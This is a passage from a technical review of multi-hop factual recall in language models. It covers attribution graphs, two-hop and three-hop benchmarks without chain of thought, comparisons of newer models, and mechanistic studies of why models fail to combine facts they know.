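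This comes close to the test that would separate selection from addition, which is to change only the queries. The answer changed, which favours selection, but antonyms may be a special case. Kamath and colleagues had suspected that these heads invert the meaning of whatever they read, so such a head would carry the relation in its own weights. A head that reads "basketball" from Jordan's name does something simpler, and the relation may matter less for where it attends.

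In another case, Claude checks a fact instead of recalling one. It answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

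Geva and colleagues found facts in the matrices that determine what attention heads copy. In the banana example, the association between an object and its colour also appears in the matrices that determine where heads attend. A model may therefore be able to verify a fact without retrieving it in the way the earlier account describes.

The method worked less well on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to answers marked by "correct answer" features. They could change Claude's choice by suppressing these features at the right option and adding them at a wrong one. But error nodes obscured much of how Claude had identified 1945 as correct, so the part that most resembles fact recall remained unexplained.

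Another gap is that a high attention score for "Jordan" doesn't explain why competing positions scored lower. The negative contributions are available, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. Heads also compensate for each other. In an experiment with a repeated name, researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get the effect they were looking for, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting.

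Kamath and colleagues provide the method that was missing for fact recall, but not yet the result. Other groups are trying to make attention itself easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model.

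OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, adds a separate type of node to the graphs to represent attention, according to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* from Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. Neuronpedia supports these graphs for Qwen3 1.7B and has published a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes. That version is a natural place to check whether "capital" affects how the last token reads "Dallas".

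### One execution and the general mechanism

Even a graph with a full account of attention would explain only one output on one prompt. In their joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces", a term for the record of what a program did during a single run. A graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model computed that sum, but doesn't directly show how it adds any two numbers. The Dallas graph shows that the model used Texas, but not how it stores capitals in general.

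Two different models could produce the same Dallas graph. One might store fifty separate links from states to capitals, and the other might apply a single linear map to whatever state it has identified. In either case, the graph would contain an edge from "Texas" to "say Austin". Telling the models apart would require prompts about other states, and preferably a test of whether changing the shared map affects all the states at once.

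Ameisen and colleagues tried to get from single prompts to general connections by reading the weights between features directly. As with single-layer transcoders, part of the connection between two features at the same token is the same on every prompt:

virtual weight = (sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between) · (encoder of the target)

Interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections made little sense. Accounting for how often features are active together improved the list, but the ranking then depended heavily on those statistics.

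The approach worked better for addition. Ameisen and colleagues analyzed only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-number problems, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For instance, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. These connections form a general mechanism, or at least a larger part of one than a single graph can show.

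One could restrict the analysis to state capitals in the same way, but it would still miss the extraction step, because virtual weights leave out connections through attention. Recalling a fact normally requires attention to move information about the subject from its name to the end of the prompt.

The earlier studies instead started with averages over many prompts, which can support general predictions. For example, Chughtai and colleagues offer a partial explanation of the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In their account, enrichment and extraction lead from A to B, so training on "A is B" does not strengthen anything that leads from B to A. They describe the evidence as indirect, but a graph of a single prompt could not support any prediction about training.

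A drawback of averaging is that researchers have to decide in advance what to compare. The Google DeepMind team chose three sports and measured differences between them, which removed most of what the word "sport" contributes. The Jordan graph showed that contribution even though no one had set out to look for it. Averages can also hide variation between prompts, as Hase and colleagues showed by tracing individual facts.

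The obvious next step is to combine many graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues list as an open problem. Patel and colleagues took a step towards this by counting how often a group of features for the bridge entity appears in a hundred graphs of capital questions. Merging graphs is harder than counting groups because the features in a group can differ from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. "Say a capital" could likewise be one mechanism that appears as different features for different states, or several mechanisms that share a label.

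## How well models answer two-hop questions without written reasoning

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, so it can't show how often a model successfully combines two facts. To measure that, researchers ask a model many two-hop questions, forbid written reasoning and count the correct answers. The count reveals little about how the model reached them, so much of the work goes into ruling out correct answers it could reach without combining two facts.

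### Separating composition from knowledge

A model that gets a two-hop question wrong may not know one of the facts, or it may know both and fail to combine them. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap to isolate the second kind of failure. They looked only at questions where a model answers every single-hop part correctly, and measured how often it still gets the full question wrong. Yang and colleagues measure latent composability, the share of such questions that a model answers correctly without written reasoning.

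Both measures follow from the same table. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions, with these invented results:

| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 45 | 15 |
| Model lacks at least one fact | 6 | 34 |

compositionality gap = 15 / (45 + 15) = 25%

latent composability = 45 / (45 + 15) = 75%

The two percentages add up to 100% if they use the same questions and rules for answering. Plain accuracy is 51% because the model lacks a fact for 40 of the questions. If it learned more single facts, its accuracy would probably rise even if it got no better at combining them. Press and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the GPT-3 family. Larger models improved faster on single facts than on combining them, so the gap didn't shrink.

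The six correct answers in the bottom row need another explanation. The single-hop test may have missed a fact the model knows, or the model may have reached the answer without combining the two facts. If such shortcuts exist, they probably also account for some of the 45 correct answers in the top row. Suppose 20 of the 60 questions in that row allow a shortcut and the model gets 19 of those right. Without them, latent composability falls to 26 out of 40, or 65%.

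### Correct answers without a bridge entity

A model can learn a direct link between the first entity and the answer if the two often appear in the same training text. It can also guess a common answer. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model could name the host in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without knowing the year. Sometimes part of the question is enough, as when a model associates the song title directly with Yoko Ono.

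Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how common the first kind of shortcut is. They took 3,000 chains of two to four facts from MQuAKE and counted how often the first entity and the final answer appear together in Wikipedia. In more than two thirds of the chains, the pair appeared together at least once, and in some, over 10,000 times. For a question about where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, the count for "Fanta" and "Atlanta" is 25,834. The count is zero for Nick Rimando and London, the answer to a question about the capital of the country where his sport originated.

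Some of the high counts look inflated. The Wikipedia data has about 6.4 million rows, so the Fanta figure would mean that one row in 250 mentions both the drink and Atlanta. The search may have matched longer words such as "fantasy". The share of chains with a possible shortcut could therefore be somewhat lower than two thirds, although the counts correlated with those from a second collection of text (0.74).

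Co-occurrence shows that a model could have learned a shortcut, so Ju and colleagues also looked for signs that GPT-J uses one. They found the knowledge neurons that matter for the single-hop questions and calculated what share of them also matter for the full question. A model that works through the steps should reuse many of these neurons. They did this for prompts that ask for the answer directly and for prompts that ask for a chain of thought first:

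| How often the two entities co-occur | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 times | 3.41% | 3.61% |
| More than 10 times | 2.89% | 3.46% |

The overlap is lowest for direct answers about pairs that often co-occur, which fits the idea that the model skips steps in those cases. But all four numbers are tiny and less than a percentage point apart. With a lower threshold for counting neurons, the overlap for rare pairs was slightly higher for direct answers (3.09%) than with chain of thought (3.01%). The comparison between prompt types is also uneven, because a chain of thought puts the bridge entity into the text, where its name can activate the neurons that respond to it.

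Knowledge editing can also reveal shortcuts, because a model that relies on a direct link keeps giving the old answer after an edit to one of the facts in between. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of failures in multi-hop editing to shortcuts. The share ranges from 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method, and they count a case if at least one of three phrasings failed in this way. Such failures became less common when they erased the neurons associated with frequent shortcuts.

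An outdated answer doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, though, because an edit can also fail if it is made in a layer too early to affect the second hop.

### SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to measure latent composability with as few shortcuts as possible. They excluded queries where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose relations and facts that make such links unlikely, and removed cases where a model could guess the answer or get by with only part of the query. (An alternative is to fine-tune models on invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did, which rules out memorised answers altogether.)

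The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached a latent composability of 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. So some 2024 models could combine two facts internally without a shortcut, but not for every kind of fact.

Missing knowledge can't explain the 5%, because latent composability only counts queries where the model can recall both facts separately. The models also did much better when they could write out the intermediate step, which again suggests that the problem is combining facts internally.

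Part of the contrast may come from the first hop. Yang and colleagues found that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the types of query where latent composability is higher. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why years should be harder to represent than countries. One plausible reason is that training text contains many sentences about France or Japan but relatively few about 1984 itself, which would give models more practice at looking up facts about countries. Years are also similar to one another, so a hidden state that only roughly encodes "the early 1980s" may be useless for the second lookup, while a rough representation of France could still be enough to retrieve Paris.

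The Dallas prompt is an unusual test case. Dallas and Austin surely appear together in many documents, so a strict co-occurrence filter would exclude it. This is consistent with the Texas step that researchers found in Claude and Gemma, since those graphs also contain a shortcut. But accuracy alone on questions like this is weak evidence of composition.

### Newer models on chains of ordinary facts

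In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested newer models on facts they had learned in ordinary training. One of his two-hop questions asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death.

A program builds the questions from templates. Most start with a fact whose value is a number, such as an atomic number, an age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The number then determines an element, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Further hops lead to a state's motto or an award winner's date of birth.

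This makes memorised links unlikely, because people have little reason to write about Tesla's age and the matching element together. Greenblatt also chose templates with many possible answers, so that a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. He also checked that Claude Opus 4.5 could recall the facts the questions relied on. It answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

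Without written reasoning, accuracy was much lower but had clearly improved since GPT-4:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. These accuracies aren't adjusted for whether a model knew the individual facts, so missing knowledge could partly explain GPT-4's low scores.

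The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with "filler", a count from 1 to 300 after the question. The count contains no information about the answer, but the model runs all its layers at each extra token. Without filler, Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions, while Opus 4's two-hop accuracy fell from 31% to 17%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. The benefit presumably comes from more parallel computation, because extra tokens don't increase the number of layers a standard transformer runs in sequence.

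Hidden reasoning was a concern with Gemini 3 Pro because users can't switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt showed the model 20 example questions, wrote the start of its reply, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that undisclosed reasoning seriously inflated the results at a bit under 10%. Gemini's scores support this estimate. They stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which the model could probably have solved with real reasoning, and they didn't change substantially under a much higher token limit.

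These results supersede the most pessimistic reading of the 2024 experiments, which was that models almost never combine facts internally when the bridge entity is something like a year. Of the ten three-hop questions Greenblatt lists as examples of Gemini's successes, eight use the year of an award as a bridge entity. His questions aren't exactly comparable to those in SOCRATES, because they include "1900 +", which reveals part of the year.

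Larger and better models now also appear to be better at combining facts. Press and colleagues had found no such improvement within the GPT-3 family, and Yang and colleagues found none for the second hop in LLaMA 2 models. But two-hop accuracy rose about sixfold from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, which is probably too much for better recall of single facts to explain. Progress hasn't been steady, since Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The gap between latent and written reasoning, another finding from 2024, also remains. Opus 4.5 answers nearly all of these questions with written reasoning but less than a third of the two-hop ones without it.

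Two further experiments suggest why the chains are hard. In one, Greenblatt put the facts for each hop into the prompt as tables. With repeats, Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a chain in a single pass, at least when it can match text in the prompt instead of recalling facts from its weights.

In the other, models had to recall several facts independently and add them up. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that, without written reasoning, future models would still struggle to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. His harder question adds Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube and asks for the element with that atomic number, so the model must use the sum to recall another fact. Gemini answered that correctly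 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

### US states as bridge entities

Texas may be an unusually easy bridge entity. People often write about the capitals, cities and populations of US states, as they do about those of countries, so results for states might be closer to the 80% for countries than to the 5% for years.

There is little evidence available. Gemma 3 4B did almost as well on Zahedi and colleagues' questions about US cities as on those about cities elsewhere, which suggests that states and countries are similarly difficult for that model. But the researchers didn't exclude shortcuts, and some of the errors may come from missing facts.

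Greenblatt includes questions with an unnamed state as a bridge entity but doesn't report accuracy separately for them. Among his examples of three-hop questions, such a state appears in four of the ten that Gemini 3 Pro got right and five of the ten it got wrong. Twenty examples are too few to show whether a state makes the chain easy, but these don't suggest that it does. His questions identify the state by the order in which it joined the union, which is far more obscure than Dallas being in Texas. Familiarity can matter a lot. With a set of more familiar facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

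Neither these results nor the headline figures from SOCRATES measure latent composability for US states with shortcuts removed. The obvious test would be to pair cities from many states with their state capitals, drop the pairs that often appear together, and compare results on the rest with results on similar questions about countries.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, an informal comparison of two OpenAI models suggested another large improvement. Its author wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, collecting 540 answers per model. The author instructed the models not to reason and to give the final answer on the first token.

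Astra was never worse than Sol on any prompt. The author singled out several that Sol mostly failed, and six of them form two series in which each question replaces a name or phrase in the previous one with a description:

| Question | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain in sake | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with the grain described through a country's flag and national drink | 100% | 5% |
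| Element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after | 100% | 30% |
| Same, with Belgrade described as the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The second series is more informative because only one link changes at a time. Even the Belgrade version takes three steps, from the city to the inventor, from his surname to a number, and from the number to an element. Astra's accuracy dropped as the chain got longer, most sharply when the last link was added, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. The author roughly estimates that Astra's limit is around four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol.

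The models probably didn't memorise the answers, since the author made up many of the questions for this test. Shortcuts within the chain are harder to rule out. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might find the surname without first working out the capital. Guessing could also help a little, because most surnames have between four and ten letters and only a handful of elements have atomic numbers in that range. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore weak evidence that it completes the whole chain. But Sol could have used the same shortcuts and guesses, and it still scored only 0% to 4% on the three longer versions, so they probably don't explain most of Astra's success.

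OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer, and the outputs contained no reasoning, which suggests that the models did not write out hidden steps. The token count is OpenAI's own, but Astra's errors point the same way, since a model that secretly wrote out its steps would probably get the longer chains right more consistently. Both models also failed every time to decode a short message in cipher, a task where written steps would help.

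Astra may not be a standard transformer, so we should be careful about comparing it with earlier models. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design, also known as a looped transformer, that runs some layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers objected that the report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited the looping.

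If the report is right, Astra still wrote nothing down when it used zero reasoning tokens, but a bridge entity that became available late could go through the fact-storing layers again, much as it does in Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments. The two-hop account rules this out for ordinary transformers. The results may therefore be weak evidence of what an ordinary transformer could do. Better training may also explain much of the improvement, and comparing two models that differ in many ways can't separate these explanations.

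### How long a task models can do without writing

Other researchers measure latent reasoning by the length of the tasks that models can do without a chain of thought. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include maths, coding and general knowledge. They estimated how long a person would need for each question, using existing data for some benchmarks, small trials for others and a language model's estimates for the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

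P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a · log t))

Here t is the human solving time, and a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The time horizon is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes, and across models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The doubling time is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues used prompts and constraints on the output format to prevent written reasoning. They withhold the datasets to keep them out of future training data. They acknowledge that some benchmarks test factual recall, so the horizon doesn't purely measure reasoning.

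Extending the trend gave a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. Astra seems to have passed that in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* uses 37 of the benchmarks to give a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour for Astra, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, based only on maths.

The range depends on a questionable assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit the curve. On the real data from the short-answer tasks, the fitted curve is so flat that Astra's success rate falls to 80% at a task length of one minute but doesn't fall to 50% until two and a half hours. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the horizon to about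 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks of several hours, and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

The evidence that Astra does better than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks doesn't depend on this assumption. Astra scored at least as high on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. On a lookup task with several hops, accuracy rose from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra. Astra made no mistakes even with ten hops, far more than the four to five in the September comparison. If the lookup task supplies its links in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did, that difference would be easy to explain.

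Task length is also a poor guide to how well a model chains recalled facts. The September comparison includes a guess that a person who knows all the facts could answer the questions about airports and elements in under two minutes, well below even the low end of Astra's estimated horizon. Astra still gets the longest question wrong four times out of five.

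## Why models fail to combine facts they know

Tests on ordinary facts can show that a model fails to combine two facts it knows, but not why. Researchers rarely know which facts appeared together in a model's training data, or which ones the model had to combine during training. Several groups have therefore invented facts and controlled how models learned them.

### Invented facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. The couples exist only in this dataset, so the models could not have learned a link between Russ and Showing from earlier text. The two facts appear in separate documents, which keeps the models from learning that link during fine-tuning.

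The dataset contains 693 couples. For 450 of them, the training data includes the single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without a chain of thought, so that the models can learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it includes only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing.

All four models learned the single facts, and they could answer new two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, they performed at chance. For Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers also measured the loss, which would be lower for the right city if the models preferred it even slightly. The loss was nearly the same for the right answers as for answers shuffled between questions, so the models had no such preference.

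The result changed when the researchers invented only one of the two facts. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite programming language. Llama already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. Assuming it can answer a two-hop question only when it knows the natural fact, its latent composability was roughly 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 31%.

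The model might be able to guess a few of these answers from the names, since Virtanen is a Finnish surname and some questions are about a person's country of birth. But it couldn't guess a favourite programming language from a name, so the overall result is hard to explain without two-step reasoning.

Llama also beat chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of reasoning, because Russ and Showing appear close together in the document and the model could learn to associate them directly. Accuracy fell when the researchers put facts about three other couples between the two facts, and it fell to chance with ten.

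Finally, Llama beat chance when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. Attention heads can then find the facts in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from its MLP layers. Opus 4.5 had the same advantage when it used Greenblatt's tables to follow long chains in a single pass.

### Two attempted repairs

The layers that store Hay's birthplace may run before the model identifies Hay, but layer order can't be the only reason the model fails. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the model should answer about half of the questions, but it did no better than chance.

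The researchers also tried to force Llama to store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained it on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-hop questions while updating all layers. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The test is imperfect because the last stage could have moved facts between layers, and the staged training made the model worse at recalling single facts.

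In another experiment, training rewarded the model if the bridge entity, such as "Hay", could be read from the layer-10 hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes it. The model learned to make the entity readable for the training questions but not for new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether having the bridge entity available would have been enough for the model to combine the two facts.

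The researchers suggest that the bridge entity has to play two roles that training never connects. The model learns from the fact about Russ to build a hidden state that makes it output "Hay", and from the fact about Hay's birthplace to look up a city when "Hay" is in the input. The two representations of Hay may be so different that the lookup doesn't work on the one the model has just built. This seems plausible for a name that occurs in only two facts, but the researchers say they can't explain why one natural fact makes such a difference.

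### Grokking and the second copy

Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch offer a possible explanation. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on 2,000 invented entities with 20 random facts each. They built two-hop questions from 95% of these 40,000 facts, using some questions for training and others for testing. The model learned the remaining 5% of facts individually but never saw them in a two-hop question during training.

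With 7.2 two-hop questions per single fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on new two-hop questions had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation, long after a model has memorised its training data, is called grokking. On questions built from the reserved facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

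The number of facts a model has to store could explain the delay. Suppose there are N single facts and φ two-hop questions for each of them. Then

facts stored when memorising every answer = N + φN

facts stored when combining single facts ≤ 2N

For φ = 7.2, memorising requires storing 8.2N facts, while combining requires storing at most 2N. Training penalises large weights, which eventually favours the solution that stores fewer facts. Consistent with this explanation, the model generalised faster at higher φ. At φ = 18, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same φ made little difference.

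The bound is 2N rather than N because the model stores some facts twice. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to trace how the model answers. The layers up to 5 work out the bridge entity, and the layers above look up the second fact. The lower layers therefore store every single fact, and the upper layers store another copy of those used as a second hop. Training doesn't reward the model for copying the reserved facts to the upper layers, so it can't look them up as the second hop.

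When the model had memorised the training data but couldn't yet generalise, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but replacing the hidden state that contained it hardly affected the answer. The effect became strong only during grokking, so the bridge entity was available long before the model used it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. Comparison also requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can do both in the same layers. On this task, the model did generalise to reserved facts. Greenblatt's tests showed a similar contrast, since Opus 4.5 could add up numbers it recalled but couldn't use the sum to look up another fact.

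### Which of the two facts needs practice

The model could have failed on the reserved facts because of the first hop, the second hop or both. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, uses nearly the same set-up but separates these cases by adding test questions that pair one reserved fact with one practised fact (one that had appeared in two-hop training questions). The table also includes a looped version of the model, described below.

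| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Reserved | almost 0% | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model can use a fact as the first hop even if it learned that fact only in isolation, but it can use a fact as the second hop only if its training included examples that used the fact that way.

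This fits the experiments with invented facts surprisingly well. When both facts were invented, Llama had never used the second one in a two-hop question, as in the last row. When the second fact was natural, pretraining may well have given Llama some practice using it that way, as in the second row. The small model's results therefore predict that Llama would fail if the first fact were natural and the second invented, a case that *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* doesn't include.

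Some evidence suggests that models do need practice using the first fact in two-hop questions. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about fictional people and removed selected two-hop questions from the training data. When they removed all two-hop questions starting with "Bob's mother", for instance, the model couldn't answer where Bob's mother works, although it had learned who she is from a single-fact question. The same happened when they removed facts from the second position. The models generalised only when each fact had appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions.

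Model size could explain the disagreement. Johnston and colleagues used models with barely enough capacity to store the facts in their data, whereas the eight-layer model was larger and had fewer facts to learn. It also learned to use reserved first facts only late in training, after it had mastered questions made entirely of practised facts.

### Patching the bridge entity at layer 5

To find out why the two hops differ, the researchers behind the August 2026 study first checked whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way wherever it comes from. They tested this by activation patching:

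1. Take a two-hop question and find the layer-5 hidden state at the first relation, which encodes the bridge entity.
2. Replace this state with one from a single-fact prompt that leads to the same entity by a different route.
3. Check whether the model still gives the right final answer.

In the Dallas prompt, the equivalent would be replacing the "Texas" derived from Dallas with the "Texas" derived from Houston. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new questions made of practised facts. Swaps from reserved facts began to work later, as the model learned to use them as first hops. The model therefore seems to generalise once its representation of an entity is consistent enough for the upper layers to use, whichever fact it came from.

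This explains why the first hop succeeds but not why the second fails. To explain the failure, the researchers looked at what the upper layers do when the model answers a question about a single fact. The lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and a linear map can predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the layer-5 state. The upper layers only have to convert the answer into the right output format, so single-fact questions don't train them to look anything up.

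An attention experiment supports this. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect on recall of single facts. But blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, because the upper layers could no longer receive the bridge entity.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that fixed much of the problem. The researchers took hidden states for entities and relations at layer 5, combined them into the reserved facts, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the correct answers. Accuracy on questions with a reserved second fact rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions about the reserved facts. So the model had been missing a version of the fact that its upper layers could use.

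### Running the same layers twice

A looped model does not need a second copy of a fact. In the August 2026 study, the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so the model in effect runs one block of four layers twice. If the block stores Hay's birthplace, the model can look it up on either pass. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that sharing weights this way lets a model use reserved facts, but learning to use them took the model much longer than learning to combine practised ones.

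Sharing weights also affects how the model represents the bridge entity. The second pass processes hidden states with the same weights that the first pass applies to the input, so it helps if those states resemble the input. In the looped model, the hidden state of a bridge entity at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state of the same entity at layer 1 in a prompt that names it. In the standard model, the similarity was about 0.

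They then tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights. After each round of normal training, they fed the input vectors for all the single facts directly into layer 5 and trained the upper half of the model on them. This gave the upper layers their own copy of every fact. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was reserved, but was about 4% when both were. When only the first fact was reserved, accuracy was about 6%, compared with over 80% in the standard model.

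The model therefore needs both a copy of the fact in its upper layers and a representation of the bridge entity that works with this copy. The extra training seems to have disrupted that representation for reserved first facts. Training the two halves separately worked somewhat better, with 25% accuracy when the first fact was reserved and 15% when both facts were, but this was still far worse than the loop.

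The exact benefit of looping is uncertain because *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* contains two sets of results for the looped model. When both facts were reserved, the figure is 84% in the main results, as shown in the table, but 60% in an appendix. Both are far above the standard model's figure. On ordinary-language questions based on Wikidata, looped models reached 74% to 79% when the second fact was reserved and 62% to 66% when both were.

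### The cost in parameters and training data

If an ordinary transformer has to learn facts twice, two-hop questions should take up more of its capacity. Johnston and colleagues tested this prediction. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. The researchers calculated how many bits different strategies would need and compared this with what models of different sizes had learned. For N people and R relations between them, the approximate costs are:

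| Strategy | Bits | Relative cost for R = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and reuse it | N · R · log₂ N | 1 |
| Store each fact twice, once per hop | 2 · N · R · log₂ N | 2 |
| Memorise every two-hop answer | N · R² · log₂ N | 17 |

The results without a chain of thought matched the two-copy strategy best. With a chain of thought, models came closer to storing each fact once, as expected if writing out the intermediate step lets them reuse the same copy. The method is rough, since models trained on only single facts stored about 1.6 bits per parameter in this set-up rather than 2. But errors of this size are too small to obscure a factor of 17.

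Linear probes would not have revealed the difference between the strategies. Johnston and colleagues found that the bridge entity was no easier to read from models that combined facts than from models that had memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found clear bridge entities. Johnston and colleagues' result is another reason not to rely only on whether a probe can read the bridge entity.

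Longer chains also need much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops, with 500 entities and 20 relations. The model learned two-hop questions almost perfectly from 20,000 examples. Three-hop questions took 200,000 examples and four-hop questions two million. With half as many examples, accuracy on both three-hop and four-hop questions was below 7%.

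To find out why, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of the four-hop chains. The model still had to combine four facts, but it needed no more examples than for two hops. The amount of data needed therefore depends more on the number of possible combinations of relations than on the number of steps. Training on short chains before longer ones reduced this amount, but it still grew with chain length.

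They describe this growth as exponential, but three chain lengths are too few to establish that firmly. The amount of data fell as a share of all possible questions, from 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four. Even so, ordinary text probably contains only a tiny fraction of the possible four-hop combinations of facts, so a pretrained model can't learn long chains by seeing most of them.

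### Edits that don't reach two-hop answers

Knowledge editing can be used to look for second copies of facts in pretrained models. If a model uses the same stored fact for single-fact and two-hop questions, editing that fact should change the answers to both. In the MQuAKE tests of GPT-J, ROME edits usually changed only the answers to single-fact questions.

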